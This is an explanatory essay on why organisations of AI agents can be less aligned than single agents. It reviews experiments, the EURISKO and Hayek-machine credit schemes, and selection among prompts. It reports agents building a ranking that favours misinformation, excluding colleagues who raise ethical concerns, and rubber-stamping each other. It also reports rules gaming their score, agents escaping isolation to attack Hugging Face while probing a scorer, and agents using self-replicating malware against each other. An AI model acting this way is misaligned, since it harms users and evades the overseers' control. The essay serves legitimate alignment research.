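Hendrycks supports his claim about delegates with examples from government, business and biology. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging people to eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. A company's departments have an incentive to preserve themselves and make the rest of the company depend on them. People rely on gut bacteria to digest food, but if antibiotics kill the competing species, the survivors may multiply out of control and cause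 diarrhoea.

The cheese campaign shows how assigned subgoals can conflict. It doesn't really support the claim, because the government had assigned both agencies the tasks they were pursuing. Anderson reports that a more extreme conflict arose when Anthropic put Claude agents into a shared codebase with slightly different instructions, such as to convert the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware. This is evidence that agents can pursue an assigned subgoal far past what anyone wanted, but their disagreement came from the instructions.

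Gut bacteria and company departments have interests that nobody assigned. The bacteria evolved to reproduce, and the people in a department had ambitions before the company hired them. A coder that consists of a language model and a page of instructions didn't get goals in either of these ways, so anyone who extends the claim to AI organisations has to explain where the coder's own goals would come from. The possible sources are the model's training and the weekly contest between versions. Delegation doesn't by itself create such goals, but it gives them an opportunity to do damage.

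### What human organisations add

Sociologists described similar failures long before there were AI agents. Merton (1940), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, argued that officials who have learned to follow rules strictly may come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, which he called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The US authorities held that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because his time on Byrd's expedition, though it was American, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

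March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, described three mechanisms that reinforce one another and lead a department's members to judge everything by the department's subgoal. Individuals notice what fits the subgoal and overlook what doesn't. Colleagues in the same department mostly talk to each other, and so confirm each other's view. The division of labour determines what information reaches each department, so a sales team hears about customers and a production team hears about costs.

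The last of these mechanisms carries over to AI organisations most directly, since a coder may see only its ticket and some files. Talk within a unit could work similarly among agents that email one another. Merton's account carries over less well, because he explained displacement partly by the official's career, in which promotion by seniority and a pension reward caution and conformity. A coding agent has no pension and may not exist next week, so it has nothing to protect unless its training or the weekly contest has given it some equivalent.

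Employees also have lives outside the firm, which can help the firm's aim as well as hurt it. A bookkeeper who knows that patients hate having their illnesses named in the post may object to the reminder even though no manager mentioned privacy. She has friends who are patients, and she can resign or go to a newspaper. A language model has read a great deal about privacy, so it might object too, but one has to test whether it does so from inside a narrow role.

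One commenter on "Subsystem Alignment" suggested learning from how shareholders try to align managers and how managers try to align their subordinates. Manheim replied that the economic theory of such relationships assumes one can express the goal as a good metric. The planner with the clinic's request is in a worse position because it may not be able to express the whole goal.

### Twelve tasks, alone and in a team

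Shen and colleagues ran the best test so far of how dividing a task affects a language model's conduct. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks went to a simulated consultancy, and each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months and mentions that low-income households and certain minorities bring in the most revenue. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of this kind of discriminatory lending.

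The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email one another in rounds, and a communication director then writes the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate deliberations among them before writing its own proposal.

Each of the two software tasks contains a conflict that no program can fully resolve. One is to recommend 50 news articles that attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tend to get more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients have it, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. If discharging a patient costs 1 unit, the average cost per patient is 8 units when everyone is treated, 2.75 when only those with sepsis are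 treated, and 1 when nobody is. The team can therefore always cut costs by treating fewer people, at the risk of missing some who are ill.

The software's scores come from running the finished program on new data. Views or average cost measure the business goal, and the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases measures ethics. For the consultancy, seven language models rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The business rubric included innovation, cost savings and speed. The ethics rubric had eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so the consultancy's ethics score measures how well a proposal keeps to the developer's specification, not morality in general.

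The two scales are not entirely independent. The business rubric measures whether a proposal sticks to the client's problem or switches to "a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that turns the bank down and offers something kinder loses business points by design. Some of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from the rubric. This doesn't explain the organisations' lower ethics scores, which come from a separate rubric.

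The difference in ethics scores was large with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. Across the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation, on a scale of 1 to 7. On the lending task, where Shen and colleagues converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

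Only about 22% of the single agents' advantage comes from their refusing more often, which earns nearly full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the advantage was still 2.27 points. On the task of increasing sales of a painkiller, for example, the single agent's actual proposals averaged 5.16 and the organisation's 3.42.

The language models might also have given cautious wording higher scores. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, regardless of its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. The gap is smaller in the human ratings but in the same direction, and removing the refusals barely changed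 it. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the check is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size.

### How the constraint got lost

Shen and colleagues then read transcripts to see what had gone wrong. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, usually did it without considering the ethics. The single agent, which saw the whole problem, almost always discussed the ethics explicitly. This is close to what one would expect if dividing the work had filtered out the relevant information.

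One run of the news task gives a particularly clear example. An agent in the software team wrote documentation stating that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking formula:

$$\text{priority} = 0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

The team's program recommended the articles with the highest priority first. An article with a misinformation score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.87, while one with a misinformation score of 0.1 and the same confidence gets 0.31, so the program ranks the article that is more likely to be false higher. Of the 50 articles it recommended, 88% were false. The single agent's program multiplied expected engagement by a penalty for misinformation, and 20% of its recommendations were false, which was still above the 5% limit in the instructions. The team's program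 attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

The outcome in this example could occur without any agent wanting to spread falsehoods. The formula would make sense for a queue of articles awaiting human moderators, who should see the most likely falsehoods first, so the coder may have written a reasonable answer to a different task.

In other cases an agent did notice the problem, but the rest of the organisation carried on. When consultancy agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later emails. Working round objectors in this way can by itself make an organisation much less likely to refuse than its members are. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a request 40% of the time, and the others work round anyone who does. The organisation refuses only if all five do, which happens about 1% of the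 time.

Some concerns did reach the final proposal, but in a changed form. One organisation's plan for the bank targeted postcodes with low household incomes, and answered the ethical concerns with a set of documents the bank could use to defend itself against regulators. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents trained to be helpful tend to accommodate one another's requests, and so add caveats where a single agent would have changed the plan.

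The software team showed similar deference. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. The habit may come partly from training. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents deferred to one another during their cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI attributes some of this deference to training models to work as sub-agents, under an agent that directs them.

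The agents came closest to pursuing a local goal when they left objectors out of the emails, because this removed an obstacle to finishing their tasks. But it could equally be a habit of writing to whoever sends useful material. Repeating the ethical constraint in every narrow task would at least show whether the agents had only lacked information, but Shen and colleagues leave organisation-level constraints to future work.

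No selection took place either. The model and role prompts stayed the same throughout a run, and no version replaced another for scoring better. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a weekly contest would produce agents with goals of their own. It does indicate that an organisation can get markedly worse results on ethics from the same model even without such a contest. So if engineers see a rule broken after a year of weekly replacements, the replacements may not be the cause.

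The scores show the size of the gap more reliably than the transcripts show its causes, because Shen and colleagues interpreted the transcripts without varying one cause at a time. Discussion might have changed the agents' judgement even if nobody had divided the task. People are more willing to endorse breaking a norm for the greatest benefit to the greatest number when they deliberate in groups. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, which compared six language models' judgements of moral dilemmas alone and in groups.

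A less formal experiment fits the divided-work explanation better. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a team of agents drifted into a false shared account of its situation, while a single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not. The blogger guesses that the agents stuck to their own versions of events and wouldn't go beyond their job descriptions. He suggests giving one agent the job of keeping track of the overall state.

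### Other structures, other models

Narrow roles may cause the trouble, but reorganising the agents made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, arranged in a hierarchy, around a central hub, in a flat structure or at random. They also varied the mix of specialists and generalists and who could email whom. Hierarchies and hubs did slightly worse on both business and ethics.

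The agents' instructions mattered more. Some of the 90 organisations included agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. A larger share of ordinary agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. The best available compromises between the two scores all came from organisations made up entirely of ordinary agents or entirely of agents with the unethical prompts.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested more specifically for safe behaviour as an agent. A smaller gap could mean that the new model makes everyone more cautious, or that it weakens whatever makes organisations worse. To separate the two, they fitted an equation of this form:

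$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 MN$$

$M$ is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The baseline, $\beta_0$, can differ between consultancy tasks. The gap between organisation and single agent is $\beta_1$ with Opus 4.1 and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with Opus 4.5, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of the upgrade on a single agent.

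| Setting | Organisation's ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Organisation's business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

All these figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the consultancy, the upgrade removed about 91% of the ethics gap but also most of the organisation's business advantage, so a company that wanted an organisation for its better proposals would have little left to gain. On the news task, both the single agent and the organisation improved by about 0.21 on ethics, so the organisation remained just as far behind. Even in the consultancy, the organisations on Opus 4.5 sometimes produced proposals with very low ethics scores, particularly on tasks about an election and a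 car factory.

Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap. Two OpenAI models did not, but neither result is very reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, so an organisation's score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its organisations less effective than single agents. Scoring the OpenAI models by OpenAI's own published specification gave similar results, with differences on only some tasks.

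The results therefore suggest that AI organisations can be less aligned than individual agents, rather than that they always are. The title of the workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, uses "are", but the later paper's "can be" fits the evidence better. All five models also date from 2025, and the effect varied so much between two successive versions of Opus that it would be unwise to assume a gap of any particular size for the models in use today.

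*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to a diffusion of responsibility and concludes that only the choice of base model meaningfully improved ethics. The explanation is plausible, since Shen and colleagues also suspect that each agent leaves ethics to someone else. The conclusion about the base model is roughly right, though it omits the effect of the agents' instructions.

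That conclusion suggests that adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues list among their contributions experiments in which simple review failed to close the gap, but they report no method or figures for these, so it is hard to know how good the reviewers were. One possible reason for the failure is that reviewing agents in the transcripts tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

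Adding more reviewers of this kind may not help much. Suppose the billing organisation produces 100 privacy leaks, 80 of them from tickets that omitted the privacy rule. Three reviewers each read the ticket and the code, and each independently catches half of the 20 leaks that break a rule on the ticket. Together they will miss two or three of those 20. They will also miss the other 80, because they are working from the same incomplete tickets as the coders. Giving one reviewer the clinic's original request would probably catch more leaks than adding a fourth reviewer without it.

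## How scoring the parts shapes what they pursue

Even if every ticket in the billing organisation included the privacy rule, the weekly program would still need a score for each part to choose which versions to keep. But the clinics judge only the finished software. Credit assignment means working out from that judgement how much each part contributed.

### Credit for a joint result

Arthur Samuel ran into this problem in the 1950s with a program that learned to play checkers. A capture may win the game, but the move that made it possible may have come ten turns earlier. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the task as deciding which early rules should get credit for "setting the stage" for later success. In an AI organisation, the planner's work on Monday may help code pass on Thursday. Several coders also work at the same time, so the scoring has to divide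 credit among the parts as well as over time.

The easiest solution is to give each part its own score. Suppose the four coders have separate prompts and each passes 80 of 100 tickets. A new prompt leads one of them to rewrite the shared date tool to suit its own tickets. Its passes rise to 84, but the other three coders drop to 78 each because the tool now returns dates in a format their code doesn't handle. The program keeps the new prompt because that coder's score rose, although the organisation now passes 318 tickets instead of 320.

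If the other coders later get prompts with the same effect, each will gain 4 passes once and lose 2 passes three times. All four then pass 78. Every new prompt beat its predecessor by 4, and every coder does worse than at the start. In symbols, if $g_i$ is the score of part $i$ and the value of the whole, $G$, is the sum of the scores, then a change to part $i$ has the effect

$$\Delta G = \Delta g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta g_j$$

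The contest depends only on $\Delta g_i$. This can happen even if no coder has a goal of its own in any of the senses beyond having a score.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual short version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms.

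In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, high scores are partly luck, so the winning version is usually worse than its score suggests. In the causal form, the score is correlated with the aim but doesn't cause it, so prompting a coder to write long comments won't make it careful, even if careful coders write long comments. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at very high ones, for example because some checks are faulty and code must satisfy those too to get a perfect score. In the adversarial form, an agent with a different aim exploits the measure, perhaps by editing the checks.

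A prompt that won the weekly contest by luck will usually score lower the week after, even though nothing about the coder has changed. The engineers might wrongly think that the coder has deteriorated or started to cut corners.

A gap between the score and the organisation's aim is poor evidence that a part has a local goal. Only the adversarial form requires an agent that pursues something. The other three can occur even when the part is a fixed script, so the sensible first response is to repair the measurement.

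### Counting what a part adds

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, looked for a measurement that would let each member of a large group improve its own reward without harming the group. They set out their approach in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). Researchers now usually call the resulting measure the difference reward:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ stands for what all the parts do, and $z_{-i}$ for the same situation without part $i$. Part $i$'s reward is the value of the whole minus the value it would have had without that part. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.

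Suppose coder A fixes bugs 1 to 5 and coder B fixes bugs 3 to 6. Their local scores are 5 and 4, but together they fix only 6 different bugs. Without A, the organisation would have fixed 4, so A's difference reward is 2. Without B, it would have fixed 5, so B's is 1. Now suppose a new version of B fixes bugs 6 and 7 instead.

| | Original B (bugs 3 to 6) | New B (bugs 6 and 7) |
|---|---|---|
| B's local score | 4 | 2 |
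| Bugs fixed by the whole | 6 | 7 |
| B's difference reward | 1 | 2 |
| A's local score | 5 | 5 |
| A's difference reward | 2 | 5 |

A contest on difference rewards would keep the new B, which a contest on local scores would reject. Nothing B does can alter $G(z_{-B})$, which leaves B out, so any change to B changes its difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the value of the whole. Rewriting the date tool would have lowered the coder's difference reward by 2, and the program would have discarded the prompt.

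Scoring every part by the value of the whole would have the same advantage, but a coder that got worse could still score higher in a week when the planner improved. Subtracting the value the whole would have without the coder removes much of the variation in the coder's score that comes from the other parts.

However, the difference rewards don't necessarily add up to the total number of bugs fixed. In the original arrangement they add up to 3, while the coders fixed 6 bugs. If A and B had both fixed bugs 1 to 5 and nothing else, each would have had a difference reward of zero. The company could drop either coder without losing any fixes, but it would lose all five if it dropped both. The difference reward is therefore suited to judging one change at a time.

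Scoring a coder by its contribution also depends on estimating what would have happened without it. With two lists of bugs this is simple subtraction. In a working organisation, coder A might have picked up B's tickets if B hadn't been there, so the engineers have to decide whether "without B" means no replacement, a standard replacement or a new division of the work. They then have to measure the difference. Suppose the finished software meets 60 of 100 clinic requests on average with a certain coder and 58 without it. Each count varies from build to build with a standard deviation of about 5, so the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 7. To estimate the coder's contribution with a standard error of 1 request, the company would need about 48 builds with the coder and 48 without it. It might save money by having a language model predict the results without the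 coder, but then the coder's score would depend on the quality of those predictions, and Goodhart's law would apply to them too.

The measure of the whole, $G$, must also be right, because even a perfect method of dividing credit will pass any fault in $G$ down to every part. If $G$ counts the requests met but leaves out privacy, a coder that writes patient names into a log to help the other coders find their mistakes might raise $G$ by 3, and its difference reward would also rise by 3.

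### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

Long before language models, programmers built systems that automatically copied and scored their own parts. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began EURISKO, a program meant to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored each rule, like any other concept, as a record with labelled slots (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*), so one rule could examine, copy and alter another.

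A rule called H12, for example, had been useful many times. Under another rule, EURISKO was to try to generalise anything with such a record, so it made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND in one condition. The copy passed its preliminary test of relevance much more often than H12 did, but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO detected this from its records, deleted the copy and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake.

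The score, called Worth, was a number between 0 and 1,000. When a record was judged as a piece of the program, its Worth reflected factors such as how little computing time it had wasted and how many fruitful modifications had come from it. The Worth of a thing in a game reflected how useful it was to a player. In a war game called Traveller, the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles because ships came to carry armour that the gun couldn't pierce.

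Each record also listed its creator. One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it scored so highly. They watched it and found that whenever EURISKO produced a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat doesn't give the formula by which discoveries raised a rule's Worth, but as a simple illustration, suppose ten rules each make 3 good conjectures overnight, and every rule listed as a discoverer gets 10 points per conjecture. Each of those rules earns 30 points. H59 discovers nothing but adds its name to all 30 conjectures and earns 300. Its difference reward would have been zero, since EURISKO would have made the same conjectures without it.

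Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. That protects the records from tampering, but it doesn't help if the protected code gives credit for useless work.

H59 is a clear case of a part whose behaviour served its own score, but it would be a stretch to say that it had a goal. It had one fixed way to get a high Worth, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it would have found another if he had blocked that one. Another rule led to its own removal. It recommended eliminating every rule that the machine had written, and by luck it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

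Almost everything known about H59 comes from Lenat, whose published account of it is one paragraph long. The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for a profile, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which gives a slightly different version. In it, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its own name as their creator. Lenat is probably the source of both versions, so they don't corroborate each other.

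Other researchers had little chance to check this. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat kept the code private, and it was found in a Stanford archive in late 2023, after his death. A programmer called seveno4 has since published instructions for running it, in *EURISKO*. Neither reports having reproduced H59, and a new run may not produce it, because Lenat's choices shaped the original runs. During the work on Traveller, he went through the results every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited the resulting victory 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

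*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes EURISKO as dependent on its user for evaluation, a criticism it takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. H59 fits this criticism, since the program scored the rule near the maximum and people had to find the fault. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) refers to "some heuristics" that captured the criterion used to score them, which goes slightly further than the evidence. Lenat describes only one in detail, though his remark that this type of trick was hard to prevent suggests there were others.

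EURISKO also exploited the rules of the game Traveller, where a hit on a ship's crew cuts the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people become 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough to run the ship. Its fleet won the 1981 US tournament. The organisers changed the rules to exclude most of the fleet's unusual features, but the new rules had other loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982. Here Lenat was pleased, because he wanted to win the game and a loophole helped him do that as well as an insight would have. A navy that chose its ships by the same score would have ended up with 101-person crews, whose size gives no such protection in a real battle.

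### Classifier systems and the bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, worked on programs in which many simple rules act at once. Each rule in his classifier systems has a condition and an action. When the condition matches the messages on a shared board, the rule can post its own message, which may trigger other rules or make the program act. Each rule also has a score, called its strength. A search procedure such as a genetic algorithm makes new rules by altering and recombining those with high strength.

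To set the strengths, Holland proposed the bucket brigade, named after a line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. Every rule whose condition matches makes a bid:

$$b(C,t) = c \, r(C) \, s(C,t)$$

Here $s(C,t)$ is the strength of rule $C$ at time $t$, $r(C)$ measures how specific its condition is, and $c$ is a small constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders act. Each loses its bid from its strength, and the rules whose messages triggered it split that amount equally. When the environment provides a payoff, all the rules active at that moment share it equally. Strength therefore passes back from the rules that receive the payoff to the earlier rules that triggered them.

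Suppose a rule called Writer produces a bill if a patient's file is open and a message on the board announces the file. A rule called Opener opens the file and posts the message. Each bids a tenth of its strength, and a finished bill brings Writer a payoff of 20. Writer's strength settles at 200, where its bid of 20 equals its payoff. Opener receives Writer's bid, so its strength also settles at 200.

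The system doesn't need to remember which rule did what, but payoffs take time to reach the earlier rules. The first payoff strengthens only the rules active when it arrives. The rules immediately before them benefit on the next repetition, and a rule ten steps back benefits only after about ten repetitions. Holland notes that a general rule that stays active throughout a task can shorten this delay, because it is active both at the start and when the payoff arrives. But dividing payoffs equally also rewards a rule that was active at the end and contributed nothing. If three useful rules share a payoff of 60, each gets 20, but if a fourth rule that contributed nothing is also active, each of the four gets 15.

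Holland considered a rule that tries to "parasitize" another by posting the right message without doing the work. Suppose a rule called Faker posts a message that a file is open without opening one. Writer's other condition fails, so Writer doesn't act, and Faker gives up its bid and gets nothing back. If Faker's strength starts at 100 and falls by a tenth each time, it drops below 10 after 22 attempts. Other rules will outbid it long before its strength reaches zero.

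This argument works when Faker acts alone. Holland mentions the "more interesting case" in which both rules are active together, but doesn't analyse it. We can work out the outcome from his payment rule. Opener opens the file, both rules announce it, and Writer pays each of them 10. Both settle at a strength of 100, so the search procedure is equally likely to copy either. With nine Fakers, Opener and the Fakers receive 2 each and settle at 20. A new rule that opens the wrong file and starts with a strength of 30 could then outbid Opener, and the organisation would stop producing correct bills.

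Whether this occurs in practice depends on how often the two rules act together and how soon the Fakers also lose from the falling payoff. Holland argues from the payment rules and doesn't report an experiment on parasites. His argument shows that the bucket brigade removes one kind of parasite, but not whether it removes the kind that profits from work another rule is doing at the same time.

### The Hayek machine

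Schmidhuber modified the bucket brigade in the late 1980s so that rules set their own bids and the system conserved credit. Eric Baum then added strict ownership. He named his program the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices can coordinate people without a central planner. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) presents it as a way to give each agent a motive to improve the whole system's performance.

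The agents act one at a time. At each step they hold an auction, and the highest bidder pays the previous winner for the right to act. It then keeps any reward that its action brings and receives the next winner's bid. If $b_i$ is the bid of the agent that acts at step $i$ and $r_i$ is the reward at that step, its profit is

$$r_i + b_{i+1} - b_i$$

When these profits are added up over a whole task, every bid except the first counts once as income and once as a cost, so those bids cancel. The agents' combined profit is the total reward minus the first bid, so they can't all make a profit unless the task earns a reward.

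In the billing example, Opener pays 5 for the first turn and sells the next one to Writer for 15, making a profit of 10. Writer earns 20 for the finished bill, making a profit of 5. Faker can't share Opener's income, because only one agent owns the turn. To get a turn, it has to outbid Writer, say with 16, and then sell the unchanged file to Writer for 15, at a loss of 1. If it damages the file so that nobody wants the next turn, it loses all 16.

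Ownership would achieve little if agents could create money. If each payment of 10 reached the recipient as 12, two agents could sell the turn back and forth and together gain 2 per exchange without doing any work. Conservation of money prevents this because the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The profit formula resembles a difference reward. An agent's profit is what it receives for the situation it leaves behind minus what it paid for the situation it found, which estimates how much value it added. Because this estimate comes from other agents' bids, the engineers don't have to rebuild the product without each part. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, reports that prices came to estimate the future reward from using a given agent, and that a new agent could enter the market only if it had greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

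Wealth also determined which agents the system copied. In the version described in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, an agent with more than 1,000 units of money could create children, giving them some starting money and receiving a share of their later profits. Earlier versions charged agents a small tax and removed those that ran out of money, which eliminated agents that never did anything.

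Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle about moving blocks between stacks. The machine learned to solve more complex problems than any earlier learning algorithm had, and with intermediate rewards and simple descriptions of the stacks, it could efficiently solve arbitrary ones. This is good evidence that the market could assign credit over long sequences of actions. It is weaker evidence about whether agents would exploit the scoring, because Blocks World has an exact measure of success and few ways to appear to succeed without doing so.

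In the billing company, an agent could profit by selling something that only looks valuable. Suppose Faker learns to open an empty file that Writer can't distinguish from a real one. Faker buys the first turn for 6 and sells it for 15, making 9, while Writer earns no reward and loses 15. Writers that pay 15 will go bankrupt, and the price will fall. If half the files are empty, a file is worth 10 on average, so even the honest Opener gets no more than 10 for a real one. The money rules have worked as designed, but other agents bear the losses Faker causes. Patient privacy is even harder to include, because no agent owns it and a leak that surfaces a year later doesn't reduce anyone's income.

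*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Qu et al., 2026) rebuilds the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents all run on one fixed model and differ only in their prompts, which determine when they can bid and what they do. A new agent's first bid is slightly higher than the best competing bid, so the agent gets at least one trial. Agents pay rent between tasks, and the system deletes those whose wealth falls below zero. It also adds new agents, some with altered versions of successful prompts and some with corrected versions of failed ones.

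On a set of finance questions, where each agent had only one of four tools, accuracy rose from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks. A single agent with all the tools scored 45%. On mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The official figure for the same small model without those limits is 51.9%. But 57.0% seems to be the best run, and Qi and colleagues also report a mean of 43.9% for that setting, which is below the official figure.

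They also removed pieces of the market, and accuracy on the finance questions fell without the auctions, without variants of successful agents or without new replacements for failed ones. In another test they added an agent with all the tools to see whether it would take over. Its lineage expanded briefly and then shrank to one agent, while the specialists multiplied. Agents seem to have gained wealth by doing useful work in these experiments. But the tests measured accuracy, not whether some agents prospered at the expense of the rest, so the claim that local incentives were aligned with the whole remains largely an inference from better results.

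### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

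The rule H59 only added its name to a list, whereas these agents gathered information that could help them in situations they hadn't yet met. METR's finding doesn't by itself identify the agents' underlying goal. An agent that steers towards a high score would probably behave this way, but an agent that wanted to do the task properly might also try to find out what the test counted as success, especially if the instructions were unclear.

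These agents ran on models that OpenAI had trained for general use. They weren't evolved submodules, which are kept in an organisation because they outscored earlier versions of the same part. Their interest in the scorer could have come from OpenAI's training, from the way OpenAI set up the test or from the messages they sent one another.

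## Whether submodules undergo natural selection

Over many weeks, the billing company's contest between prompts looks like natural selection, in which a species changes because some animals leave more offspring than others. If the likeness is close enough, what biologists know about selection could help predict how the coders will behave after a year. In particular, traits that help a prompt get copied might spread even if they harm the clinics.

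### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) states that a population evolves as long as three conditions hold: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how many descendants they leave. Lewontin's 1985 version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, applies the conditions to single traits, so one can ask whether they hold for a coder's habit of skipping a check separately from its other traits.

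These conditions don't refer to genes. Lewontin says that inheritance can be cultural and that individuals don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Prompts likewise undergo selection if the program copies some more than others because of their content.

Biologists also distinguish the thing that gets copied, the replicator, from the thing whose success determines how much copying happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the second an interactor. In the weekly contest, the prompt is the replicator and the whole coder, including its model and tools, is the interactor. A prompt can therefore win because it suits one model, and lose its advantage when the company changes models.

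| Part | Do versions differ? | Do new versions resemble old ones? | Do their traits affect copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, five wordings compete each week | Yes, the variants are edits of the last winner | Yes, the best scorer goes to all four coders |
| Tools | Yes, if coders write rival tools for the same job | Yes, if coders edit existing tools | Only if the company keeps or drops tools by their results |
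| Memories | Yes, coders write different notes | Yes, if new coders receive old notes | Only if some notes spread more than others because of what they contain |
| Workflows | Yes, if the program tries several | Yes, if it edits the best one | Yes, though only one workflow runs at a time |
| Model weights | Not inside the company, if all six sub-agents run on one model | Usually, between one model and its successor | Only where someone compares several models and builds on the best |

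Prompts are the clearest case of submodules undergoing natural selection. Ordinary training of a model's weights doesn't meet the conditions for natural selection by itself, since it adjusts one set of weights in small steps and doesn't copy some sets more than others. Selection can still take place among finished models. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and training environments that developers reuse because they worked before.

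The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* uses Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In a typical case, copying is faithful, most changes are small, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. The weekly contest has only five candidates, and luck plays a large part in the result. The language model can also rewrite half a prompt at once or paste in a good line from the tester's prompt, while few animals could change their genes in these ways. The coders' prompts do undergo selection, but the case is not typical, so results about wild animals may not apply.

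### From selection to local goals

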